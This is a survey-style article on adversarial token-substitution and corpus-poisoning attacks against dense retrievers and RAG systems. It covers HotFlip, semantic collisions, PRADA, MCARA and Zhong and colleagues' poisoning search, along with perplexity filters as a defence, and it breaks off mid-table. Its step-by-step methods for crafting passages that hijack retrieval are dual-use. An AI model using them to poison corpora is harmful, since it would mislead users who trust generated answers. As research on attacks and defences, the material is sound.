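# Adversarial token-substitution attacks on dense text retrievers and methods for keeping their outputs fluent

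## How dense retrieval ranks text and how attacks on it are measured

A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and documents into vectors, called embeddings, and ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Unlike keyword methods such as BM25, which score a document by the query words it contains, a dense retriever can give similar embeddings to texts that share no vocabulary. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. A passage that calls Sauron a "villain" answers the question, but a keyword system would have trouble finding that passage.

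A similarity score measures only how close two vectors are, so a document can score high for a query without answering it. An attacker who chooses words freely can therefore search for a text whose vector is close to those of many queries. Such a text is called an adversarial passage, and adding adversarial passages to a searched collection is called corpus poisoning. The first adversarial passages were strings of unrelated word fragments that a simple filter could catch. Later methods are designed to produce text that reads normally.

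Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that a retriever supplies, made attacks on retrievers more serious. A reader can spot a dubious document in search results and skip it, but may never see the documents behind a generated answer. The collections also often draw on sources that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fed poisoned documents to ten language models and found all of them substantially vulnerable, though Claude was much less so than the rest.

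### Encoders, similarity and top-k search

A dense retriever has two encoders, neural networks that map text to a vector. One handles queries ($E_Q$) and the other handles passages ($E_P$), which are documents or chunks of documents. In many models the two are the same network. Both take in text as tokens, meaning words or word pieces. The simplest score for a query $q$ and a passage $p$ is the inner product of their vectors, also called the dot product:

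$$s(q,p) = E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p) = \lVert E_Q(q)\rVert \, \lVert E_P(p)\rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors and the double bars denote length. Cosine similarity is just $\cos\theta$, so the two measures agree when the vectors have length 1. Otherwise they can rank passages differently. For example, suppose a query has the vector (1, 0) and two passages have the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (2, 2). Cosine similarity ranks the first passage higher, 0.99 to 0.71, because its vector points in almost the same direction as the query's. Inner product ranks the second higher, 2 to 0.9, because its vector is longer.

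Attackers can also raise a passage's score in inner-product retrievers by making its vector longer. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, found that their adversarial passages had unusually long vectors. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues found the inner product more vulnerable to attack than cosine similarity.

A search system computes all passage vectors in advance and stores them in an index. When a query arrives, the system computes the query's vector and returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores. A passage's score for a query does not depend on the rest of the collection, so an attacker with a copy of the model can compute it without seeing the collection. The attacker still does not know the passage's rank, because that depends on the scores of the other passages.

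Developers train the encoders contrastively: for each query they supply one relevant passage $p^+$ and several irrelevant ones $p^-_j$, and adjust the network to minimise

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The loss falls as the relevant passage's score rises relative to the others. The irrelevant passages are ordinary text, so this training does not teach the encoder to place manipulated text far from queries.

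### The retrievers and test collections that recur

Most attack papers test some of the same few models. DPR, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, uses two separate encoders built on BERT, a language model whose base version has about 110 million parameters. It is trained on questions paired with passages that answer them. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced ANCE in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*. ANCE uses one encoder for both queries and passages and trains against the hardest irrelevant passages from the whole collection. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained Contriever without labelled data in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, treating two random excerpts of one document as a matching pair. All three models score a passage by the inner product of its embedding and the query's.

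E5 uses cosine similarity. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe its training in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*. They filtered 1.3 billion text pairs, mostly from Reddit and web pages, down to about 270 million, trained the model on those, and then refined it on labelled data.

Newer embedders start from large language models. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) extended the E5 line to Mistral-7B, and *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) lists Qwen3-Embedding, NV-Embed-v2 and SFR-Embedding in this class. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) released models with open weights and 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They append an end marker to the text and use the last layer's output at that marker as the embedding. On the English part of MTEB, a broad test of embeddings, the largest scored 75.2, compared with 65.5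 for a multilingual E5 model. Much of the evidence on attacks concerns the older and smaller retrievers.

Two collections supply most of the queries. *Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) uses real, anonymised Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia pages. *MS MARCO* (2016) has about a million questions from Bing's logs and 8.8 million web passages. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) is a suite of 18 datasets covering nine kinds of retrieval task, from fact checking to finding duplicate questions. The collections vary enormously in size, and Natural Questions comes in two versions because DPR's developers divided Wikipedia differently. The last column below gives 50 planted passages as a share of each collection.

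| Collection | Passages | Test queries | Share of 50 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, DPR version | 21,015,324 | 3,610 | 0.0002% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 0.0006% |
| Natural Questions, BEIR version | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 0.002% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 171,332 | 50 | 0.03% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 648 | 0.09% |
| ArguAna (counter-arguments) | 8,674 | 1,406 | 0.6% |

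### What the attacker can do, and to which queries

Early attacks on text ranking made small edits to an existing document to raise or lower its rank for one or a few queries. Corpus poisoning instead adds new documents. Neither changes the retriever, unlike training-data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, give the fullest account of such an attacker. The attacker can insert a small number of passages but cannot read the collection, which may change daily, or modify the model's weights. The passages must rank high and carry a message the attacker chooses. The attacker also submits text rather than tokens. Different token sequences can decode to the same string, so the retriever may split a passage into different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised, and the passage may lose much of its score.

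Ben-Tov and Sharif assume the attacker has white-box access, meaning access to the retriever's weights and gradients. A gradient measures how the score would respond to small changes in the input. They defend this assumption by noting that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open source, and that one small public model had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025.

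A black-box attacker has no access to the retriever's weights or gradients, but papers differ on whether the attacker can query it. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues rules out queries, while other papers allow them. This difference matters because queries can reveal which model is running. In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested 53 retrievers with an attacker who had access to 19 of them. The attacker identified the hidden model every time from full rankings, and in 94.3% of attempts from an unordered list of the top three passages.

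When the system showed only a generated answer, the rate was still 92.5%. In this case, the attacker prepares queries for each candidate model that retrieve passages on a chosen topic under that model but seldom under others, then checks which queries produce answers that reveal the topic. Zhong and colleagues had found that adversarial passages made for one retriever almost never work on another, with success below 0.5% even between closely related models. Garra and colleagues used this poor transfer to identify the hidden model. Keeping a model secret therefore gives less protection than the poor transfer had suggested, and little if the model is publicly available. If it is a commercial model behind an interface, an attacker who learns its name can compute embeddings but still has no gradients.

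The attacker also has to choose which queries to target. The easiest target is one query known word for word. A harder one is every query about a concept, such as a public figure, when the attacker has only a sample of what people might ask. The hardest is any query, whatever its topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif regard the concept case as the realistic one, since someone spreading a falsehood about a politician wants to reach people who search for that politician.

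Geometry explains the order, because a passage's average inner product with a set of queries equals its inner product with the mean of the query vectors. The attacker is therefore aiming at a single point. Queries on one concept cluster around their mean, but when queries cover many topics, a passage near their mean may be close to none of them. Attackers usually address this by sorting the queries into clusters and writing one passage for each.

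### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the top-k attack success rate: the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears among the first $k$ results. With $Q$ the test queries, $C$ the original collection and $A$ the planted passages,

$$\mathrm{ASR}@k = \frac{\left|\{\,q \in Q : A \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(q,\, C \cup A) \neq \varnothing\,\}\right|}{|Q|}$$

If at least one adversarial passage reaches the top ten for 300 of 1,000 queries, the top-10 rate is 30%. Unless the attack targets known queries, the test queries should be ones the attacker did not use to write the passages.

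The choice of $k$ alone can change how successful an attack appears. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted ten passages per concept in MS MARCO. On six of nine retrievers, these passages reached the top 10 for more than half of the concept's queries on average. They reached the top 100 for close to 100% of queries on all nine.

Planting more passages also makes the attack more effective. Against ANCE on Natural Questions, Zhong and colleagues measured a top-20 rate of 1.0% with one passage, 14.7% with ten and 34.3% with fifty.

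If everything else stays fixed, adding genuine documents to the corpus can only lower the rate, because a new document may push a planted one out of the top $k$ but can never pull one in. But the content of the documents and queries can matter more than the size of the corpus. Zhong and colleagues used Natural Questions to write 50 passages against Contriever, then inserted them into other collections. The top-20 rate was 100% on HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million passages, and 69.6% on ArguAna, which has fewer than nine thousand. HotpotQA's questions resemble those of Natural Questions, while ArguAna's queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words. Zhang and colleagues added more texts with correct answers to Natural Questions. For one attack, their retrieval score for the planted texts, which runs from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.96 to 0.19.

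A fixed set of planted passages has to work for more queries as the number of targets grows, so an attack that plants several passages per query is not comparable with one that plants fifty for thousands of queries. The number of test queries also limits the precision of the reported success rate. TREC-COVID has only 50, so each query changes the rate by two percentage points, and a rate of 90% means the attack succeeded on 45 queries.

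Researchers define a successful attack differently. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the language model gives the attacker's answer, which is a stricter test than retrieval. The attack that scored 0.96 on retrieval produced the wrong answer 62% of the time. Figures from different papers are therefore seldom directly comparable, and the most reliable comparisons come from studies that tested several attacks in one set-up.

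### Perplexity and the error rates of a filter

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token $t_i$ a probability in light of the tokens before it, and for a text of $n$ tokens

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Fluent text scores low. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If an attacker swaps the second token for one with probability 0.0001 and the rest stay put, the product falls to 1/160,000 and the perplexity rises to 20. (In real text the later probabilities would shift as well, since their context has changed.)

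Because perplexity is an average over the whole passage, it can hide a few strange words in a longer text. In a 100-token text with the same alternating probabilities as the four-token one, the same swap raises perplexity only from 2.8 to about 3.1. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. Zhong and colleagues and Ben-Tov and Sharif both used GPT-2, an early and small one. Text can also be predictable word by word and still make no sense, so some later detectors, known as readability filters, ask a language model whether a reader could follow it.

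A perplexity filter removes every passage whose perplexity is above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial passages it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine passages it removes. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. Some authors instead report the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate.

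Because adversarial passages are so rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can discard mostly genuine passages. At a rate of 1% on BEIR's version of Natural Questions, a filter would discard about 26,800 genuine passages. If an attacker had planted 50 passages and the filter caught them all, fewer than two in every thousand discarded passages would be adversarial. Ben-Tov and Sharif allow no false positives by setting the threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage. This makes the filter lenient, because a single unusual genuine passage can set a high threshold, and any adversarial passage at or below it gets through.

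## Gradient-guided token replacement and the first limits on unnatural text, 2018 to 2023

An attacker who can compute a passage's score still has to find one that scores well. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about $10^{135}$ possible texts of 30 tokens. Token substitution narrows the search by changing one token at a time. But trying every replacement at one position would take 32,500 runs of the encoder, and an attack may repeat this step thousands of times.

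### HotFlip and the gradient estimate

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to estimate the effect of every possible token replacement at once, and used it to fool text classifiers. In 2023, other researchers used the method to poison search collections.

A neural text model first looks up an embedding for each token and then works only with those vectors. If all the tokens but one stay fixed, the similarity score is a function $f(e)$ of the embedding $e$ at the remaining position. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by a straight line, gives the score after swapping $e$ for another token's embedding $e'$:

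$$f(e') \approx f(e) + (e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e f$$

One forward pass through the model gives the score, and one backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla_e f$. Estimating the gain from any replacement then takes a single inner product, so one matrix multiplication gives estimates for the whole vocabulary.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same estimate using one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the 1 from position $a$ to position $b$, so the estimated change in $f$ is the partial derivative at $b$ minus the partial derivative at $a$. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so by the chain rule the derivative at $b$ equals $e_b\cdot\nabla_e f$, and the two formulas agree.

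The term $e\cdot\nabla_e f$ is the same for every candidate, so omitting it does not change their order. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) uses the shorter form $e'\cdot\nabla_e f$, averaged over the target queries.

A small example shows where the estimate goes wrong. Suppose the query vector is (1, 0) and a passage has two tokens with vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1). The encoder simply averages them, so the passage vector is $p = (0.5, 1)$ and its cosine similarity to the query is 0.45. For a query vector $q$ of length 1, the gradient of the cosine with respect to the passage vector is

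$$\nabla_p \cos = \frac{q}{\lVert p\rVert} - \frac{(q\cdot p)\,p}{\lVert p\rVert^3} \approx (0.716,\ -0.358)$$

Each token contributes half of the average, so the gradient with respect to the first token is half of this, about (0.358, −0.179). The attacker has two candidates to replace the first token.

| | A = (3, 2) | B = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Short estimate, $e'\cdot\nabla_e f$ | 0.72 | 0.54 |
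| Estimated gain, $(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e f$ | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| New passage vector | (2, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
| True cosine | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Both versions of the estimate rank A first, but B makes the passage vector point in exactly the query's direction. Adding the estimated gains to the starting cosine of 0.45 gives 1.34 and 1.16, although no cosine can exceed 1. The estimate is linear, so it is accurate only for small steps, and replacing a token is a large step. It is also biased toward long embeddings because it keeps growing with step size, while the true cosine levels off.

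Attackers therefore use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. They put each shortlisted token into the text, run the encoder to get the true score, and keep the best token if it improves the score. In a test by Su and colleagues, the gradient ranked the best token first only 9% of the time, but placed it among the top ten 58% of the time. Li and colleagues re-score 100 candidates at each step, which takes far fewer encoder runs than trying the full vocabulary. Attackers must also recompute the gradient after each accepted swap, because it depends on all the other tokens.

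Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that processed news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. They combined the estimate with a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step instead of only the best one. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they fooled the classifier on 98% of the texts. Human annotators' median accuracy in naming the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%, since most people can understand text despite typos.

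Whole words were much harder to replace. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning of a film review, so the classifier's output should change too. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. Under these rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences the classifier had labelled correctly.

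Someone attacking a retriever can drop such rules, but then nothing keeps the text readable. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that, in tests on questions from the website Quora, a perplexity filter easily distinguished HotFlip's documents from the genuine top results.

### Semantic collisions, with and without a language model

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) was an early attempt to produce text that such a filter would miss. A semantic collision is a text unrelated to a given input that a model still scores as similar to it. This reverses the usual adversarial example, which keeps a text's meaning but changes the model's output. The attacker has white-box access and writes each collision for one known input.

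Their basic method, the aggressive mode, searches among mixtures of words before settling on actual words. For each position $t$ in the collision the attacker keeps a vector $z_t$ with one number per vocabulary word, and turns it into a set of probabilities:

$$\check{c}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t/\tau)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on one word. At each position, the model receives the average of all word embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. A position that is 70% "dog" and 30% "cat" gets 0.7 times the embedding of "dog" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "cat". This is called a continuous relaxation. The mixture can change smoothly, so the attacker can raise the similarity by following the gradient at all positions at once.

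The attacker then turns the mixtures of words into text with a beam search from left to right, which tries the most probable words at each position while the later positions remain mixtures, and keeps those that give the highest similarity. If the score can still improve, the attacker converts the finished text back into mixtures and starts another round. Taking the most probable word at every position gave worse results, because it ignores how neighbouring words interact.

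In the natural mode, a language model proposes the words. At each step it gives a score to every possible next word, and the attacker makes a few gradient adjustments to favour words that raise the similarity. Only the most probable words after this adjustment stay in the running. The attacker then ranks the resulting partial texts $c$ for an input $x$ by

$$(1-\beta)\,S(x,c) + \beta\,\log P(c)$$

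where $S$ is the similarity, $P(c)$ is the probability that the language model gives the text, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. For the Quora questions, Song and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, so there the language model influenced the text only through the shortlist. Energy-guided decoding, which researchers introduced for controlled writing with COLD in 2022, also combines fluency with other goals in a single score.

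Song and colleagues tested both modes on four tasks: recognising paraphrases, retrieving documents, suggesting chat replies, and picking sentences for a summary. To keep the collisions unrelated to the input, they banned the input's own content words and between 500 and 2,000 other words that the model scored as most similar to the input. In histograms of GPT-2 perplexity, the aggressive collisions were separate from genuine text, while the natural ones overlapped with it. They also set a perplexity filter to catch 90% of the collisions and measured the share of genuine text it removed, which is shown in the last two columns of the table.

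| Task and measure of success | HotFlip | Aggressive | Natural | Genuine text removed, aggressive | Genuine text removed, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences: accepted as a paraphrase | 67.3% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| Quora questions: accepted as a paraphrase | 54.8% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Document retrieval: article in the top 10 | 0.0% | 49.9% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 13.7% |
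| Chat replies: ranked first | 78.5% | 99.8% | 86.0% | 5.2% | 93.8% |
| Summaries: ranked first | 67.9% | 99.4% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 59.8% |

On news sentences, the natural mode worked as well as the aggressive mode, and the filter was useless against it. In document retrieval, the attacker inserted a collision into news articles that ranked between 900th and 1,000th for a topic, and the natural mode brought only about a quarter as many articles into the top ten as the aggressive mode. Song and colleagues suggest that the short queries with narrow meanings left less room for a fluent collision. Even so, a filter that discards 13.7% of genuine text would be unacceptable for most search engines.

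The retrieval experiment attacked a re-ranker, a slower second model that reorders the candidates from a first search, rather than a dense retriever. The re-ranker processed the query together with each sentence of the document. The chat experiment was closer to dense retrieval because one of its models encoded the conversation and the reply separately and compared them by inner product. However, the collision had to outrank only about 20 candidate replies, which is much easier than outranking millions of passages.

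A third mode exposed a weakness in perplexity as a test for unnatural text. Language models give low perplexity to repeated common words, so Song and colleagues filled part of each collision with very frequent English words and added a fluency term to the gradient search. The results were even less readable than the aggressive collisions, but in document retrieval they reached the top ten more often than the natural ones and were harder to filter out. In this mode, 20.6% of the articles reached the top ten, and the filter had to remove 29.3% of genuine text to catch 90% of the collisions. The natural collisions were not very readable either. Many of the printed examples sound plausible for a few words at a time but break off or make no sense as a whole.

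The collisions also depended heavily on the model. Of the natural collisions written for a BERT paraphrase model, 41.4% still worked on a second copy that differed only in its random starting point. None worked on RoBERTa, a related model with different pretraining.

### Synonym substitution in existing documents

Another way to keep text readable is to change only a few words of a human-written document. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *PRADA* to raise a document's rank for one query. They attacked a BERT re-ranker and assumed a black-box attacker who can submit queries and see the order of the results, but not scores or gradients.

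An attacker who cannot get gradients from the target trains a substitute, called a surrogate model. PRADA sends many queries to the target and records the rankings. It labels the top document for each query as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, and trains a second BERT model on these labels. The attacker can then compute gradients on the surrogate and hope they also apply to the target.

PRADA next identifies the most important words by computing the gradient of the ranking loss with respect to each token's embedding. It selects the tokens with the largest gradients, at most 50 in a document or 20 in a short passage, and shifts their embeddings in the direction that should raise the document's rank. The shifted vectors do not correspond to real words, so for each one PRADA picks the closest match from a list of synonyms.

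PRADA takes its synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors, which are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Ordinary word vectors often place "good" near "bad" because they appear in similar contexts. A candidate needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word. PRADA makes one replacement at a time, submits the edited document to the target, and keeps the change only if the document's rank improves.

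Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections, one of full documents and one of short passages. For each query, they attacked nine texts ranked between 11th and 100th. PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the documents while changing 4.0% of their words, and of 91.4% of the passages while changing 7.8%. Replacing words with repetitions of the query, an old spam technique, raised the rank of 93.1% of the documents and 99.5% of the passages. But three annotators judged only 6% of the documents with repeated queries to be unaltered, compared with 85% of those changed by PRADA and 88% of the originals.

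Wu and colleagues counted any rise in rank as a success, even by one place. In one of their examples, a page about Japan's government moves from 60th to 35th, where few people would see it. The edits also leave mistakes such as "did japan has". Annotators gave PRADA's documents an average of 1.37 for keeping the meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means that a reader can still understand the original information.

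The surrogate's gradients mattered less than PRADA's design suggests. When Wu and colleagues replaced the computed embedding shifts with random ones, the success rate on documents fell only from 96.7% to 94.7%. Choosing the words at random lowered it to 86.1%. It fell to 39.6% when they skipped the last stage, which tries synonyms on the real system and keeps those that work, and instead inserted the words closest to the shifted vectors. Much of PRADA's success therefore came from this last stage. A search engine could make that stage harder by limiting how often someone can resubmit a page.

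Later comparisons were less favourable to PRADA. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023) calls the perplexity of PRADA's documents excessively high. *EMPRA* (2024) tested several attacks on a ranker built on the language model ELECTRA. PRADA raised the rank of 52.8% of the easier documents and 36.5% of the harder ones, but brought only 2.2% of the easier documents and none of the harder ones into the top ten.

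### From re-rankers to dense retrievers

A re-ranker only reorders documents that the first search has already found. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, tested whether a dense retriever would still find documents that PRADA had edited to fool a re-ranker. After the edits, 38.6% of the documents dropped out of the retriever's first 100 results, and more than half ranked lower than before.

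A re-ranker processes the query and the document together, so a single well-chosen word can match a word in the query. With a dense retriever, the attacker has to move the document's single vector past those of many competing documents. PRADA did worse than repeating query words, even after Liu and colleagues adapted it to target the retriever directly.

Their own method, MCARA, keeps PRADA's outline of surrogate model, important words and synonyms, but changes the goal. It begins with the documents that the system already returns for the query and sorts their vectors into a handful of clusters. The centre of each cluster, which Liu and colleagues call a viewer, stands for one topic among the results. A small extra network then splits the target document's vector into several versions, $w_1$ to $w_n$, one for each centre $v_i$. MCARA also collects the vectors $u_j$ of the target's nearest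 neighbours outside the results. It looks for edits that lower

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\,w_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{e^{\,w_i\cdot v_i/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\,w_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

This has the same form as the contrastive loss used to train dense retrievers. Each version of the document moves towards its own part of the results and away from the document's current neighbours. Splitting the vector helped. The full method brought 69.9% of a mixed set of documents into the top 100, compared with 62.9% for a variant that used the single original vector.

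MCARA also restricts synonyms more tightly. It takes them only from words in the documents already retrieved, and it rejects a synonym if the sentence containing it exceeds a perplexity limit.

Liu and colleagues tested MCARA on coCondenser, a dense retriever based on BERT, with 500 queries. They counted the attack as successful if it moved a document into the first 100 results. It succeeded for 92.3% of documents that had ranked between 101st and 200th, 66.5% of those between 201st and 1,000th, and 50.2% of those further down. Passages were harder to promote. Even with a cut-off at 1,000 results, the attack succeeded for 41.1% of passages that started below 10,000th.

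Keeping the retriever's gradients secret gave it little protection. Success on the mixed set of documents was 69.9% with the surrogate's gradients and 71.1% with the retriever's own. However, the surrogate used the same general architecture as the retriever and was trained on its rankings, so these figures do not show how well the attack would work on a retriever very different from the surrogate.

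Liu and colleagues also measured how natural the edited documents were for the same mixed set. Five annotators rated 32 samples from each attack. The last column gives results from a spam detector that looks for unusual use of query terms, at its strictest setting. PAT is an earlier attack on re-rankers that adds a short generated phrase to the document.

| Documents | Reached the top 100 | Perplexity | Fluency, 1 to 5 | Judged unaltered | Caught by spam detector |
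|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 43.1 | 4.32 | 85% | n/a |
| Repeated query words | 61.1% | 110.6 | 2.12 | 6% | 90.1% |
| PAT | 43.1% | 62.2 | 3.62 | 76% | 46.0% |
| PRADA | 50.9% | 86.3 | 3.10 | 62% | 53.1% |
| MCARA | 69.9% | 58.1 | 3.81 | 82% | 44.1% |

MCARA had both the highest success rate and the most natural text of the four attacks. Its documents were still less fluent than the originals, with an average perplexity about a third higher. That average does not show how many of them a filter would catch. Liu and colleagues do not report how many genuine documents the spam detector flags, so the detection rates are useful for comparing the attacks but not for judging the detector.

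PRADA's documents looked much less natural here than in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, where annotators judged 85% of them to be unaltered. The two teams used different annotators and attacked different models, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

Documents that reached the first 100 results also had to get past a second model, the re-ranker, which usually ranked them low. When Liu and colleagues passed MCARA's successful documents to a re-ranker, their average position was 78.6 out of 100, and 2.1% reached the top ten.

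### What the limits cost the attacker

How natural these texts are depends on where the researchers set their thresholds. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined this for TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two well-known synonym attacks on text classifiers whose edits were claimed to keep the meaning and grammar of the original.

On average, human judges did not agree that the changes preserved the meaning. They rated TextFooler 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's texts and about a third of GeneticAttack's. Judges could also tell altered film reviews from real ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

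Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings of word pairs and passage pairs to choose stricter limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the original and edited passages, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. With these limits, judges on average agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, and their accuracy at spotting altered reviews fell to 59%.

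The attack also stopped working most of the time. The table gives TextFooler's success against BERT classifiers, first with its original limits, then with all the strict ones, and then with one strict limit removed. The last two datasets test whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Original limits | All strict limits | No word-similarity limit | No passage-similarity limit | No grammar check |
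|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. PRADA took its synonyms from the same kind of word vectors and used the 0.5 similarity threshold that Morris and colleagues found too loose. These results don't show how far PRADA's success would fall at 0.9, because raising a document by a few places is easier than reversing a classifier's answer. But PRADA scored 1.37 out of 2 for keeping the meaning, which suggests that part of its success also came from words that were not true synonyms.

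Loose limits can also make a new attack look better than it is. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but that advantage came from accepting worse replacements. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under identical limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the model.

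Removing the word-similarity limit, which was meant to preserve the original meaning, restored most of the attack's lost success, while removing the grammar check raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset. The grammar check might have reduced success more without the word-similarity limit, since a close synonym usually fits the sentence anyway.

Liu and colleagues found that loosening MCARA's perplexity limit made its attacks more successful. Removing the limit, however, raised average perplexity from 58.1 to 88.2 and lowered the share of documents that annotators judged unaltered from 82% to 60%. Without the limit, MCARA's text was about as unnatural as PRADA's.

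Synonym substitution also limits what an attacker can do. PRADA and MCARA each edit one document for one known query at a time, and the edited document must keep roughly its original meaning. This suits a website owner who wants an existing page to rank higher, but it does little for someone who wants to spread a new message across many searches.

An attacker who adds new passages has no original meaning to preserve, and so avoids the limit that weakens attacks most. Requiring fluency can still make an attack much less effective, as the drop from 49.9% to 12.3% in Song and colleagues' retrieval test shows. The first attackers to poison whole collections, in 2023, also abandoned fluency and chose tokens by gradient alone.

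## Poisoning passages built from arbitrary tokens, 2023

In December 2023, Zhong and colleagues published an attack that adds a few new passages to a collection, each aimed at thousands of queries. Earlier attackers, including Song and colleagues, had targeted one known query at a time. The new attack also had to work on queries the attacker had not seen.

### The objective and the search

The attacker has white-box access to the retriever and a sample $Q$ of queries like those that users will ask. The goal is a token sequence $a$ with the highest mean similarity to that sample:

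$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(a)$$

The mean score is only a proxy for the attack success rate. A passage that scores far above competing passages for half of the queries and just below them for the rest has a high mean but fails half the time.

Zhong and colleagues search for the passage with the gradient estimate from HotFlip:

1. Start from a randomly chosen natural passage. All adversarial passages are 50 tokens long.
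2. Draw a batch of 64 training queries and pick one token position at random.
3. Use the gradient, averaged over the batch, to shortlist the 100 most promising replacements for that token.
4. Try each of the 100 in the passage, compute its true similarity to the batch, and insert the best one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 5,000 replacement steps.

Each position is chosen about 100 times on average, and the encoder has to process 500,000 candidate passages to produce one adversarial passage. Producing one took about four hours until Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) cut the time to 15 minutes. At the original speed, 500 passages would take about 2,000 GPU hours, and Zhong and colleagues cite limited computing resources as their reason for using 50 in most experiments.

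To divide the training queries among several passages, the attacker first groups them with k-means clustering. This algorithm assigns each query vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The attacker then writes one passage per group. The Natural Questions training set has 132,803 questions, so with 50 groups each passage targets about 2,700 questions on average.

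Ben-Tov and Sharif proved that finding the best set of passages for a fixed budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. K-means is a heuristic for this problem, and they compared it with other clustering methods and a greedy search. K-means generally made the best use of the budget, although the greedy search did slightly better in some cases with few passages.

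### Success on unseen questions

The table shows the top-20 attack success rate on test questions the attacker had not used. Contriever-ms is Contriever after further training on MS MARCO. One DPR model was trained on Natural Questions alone and the other on several datasets.

| Collection and number of planted passages | Contriever | Contriever-ms | DPR, Natural Questions | DPR, several datasets | ANCE |
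|---|---|---|---|---|---|
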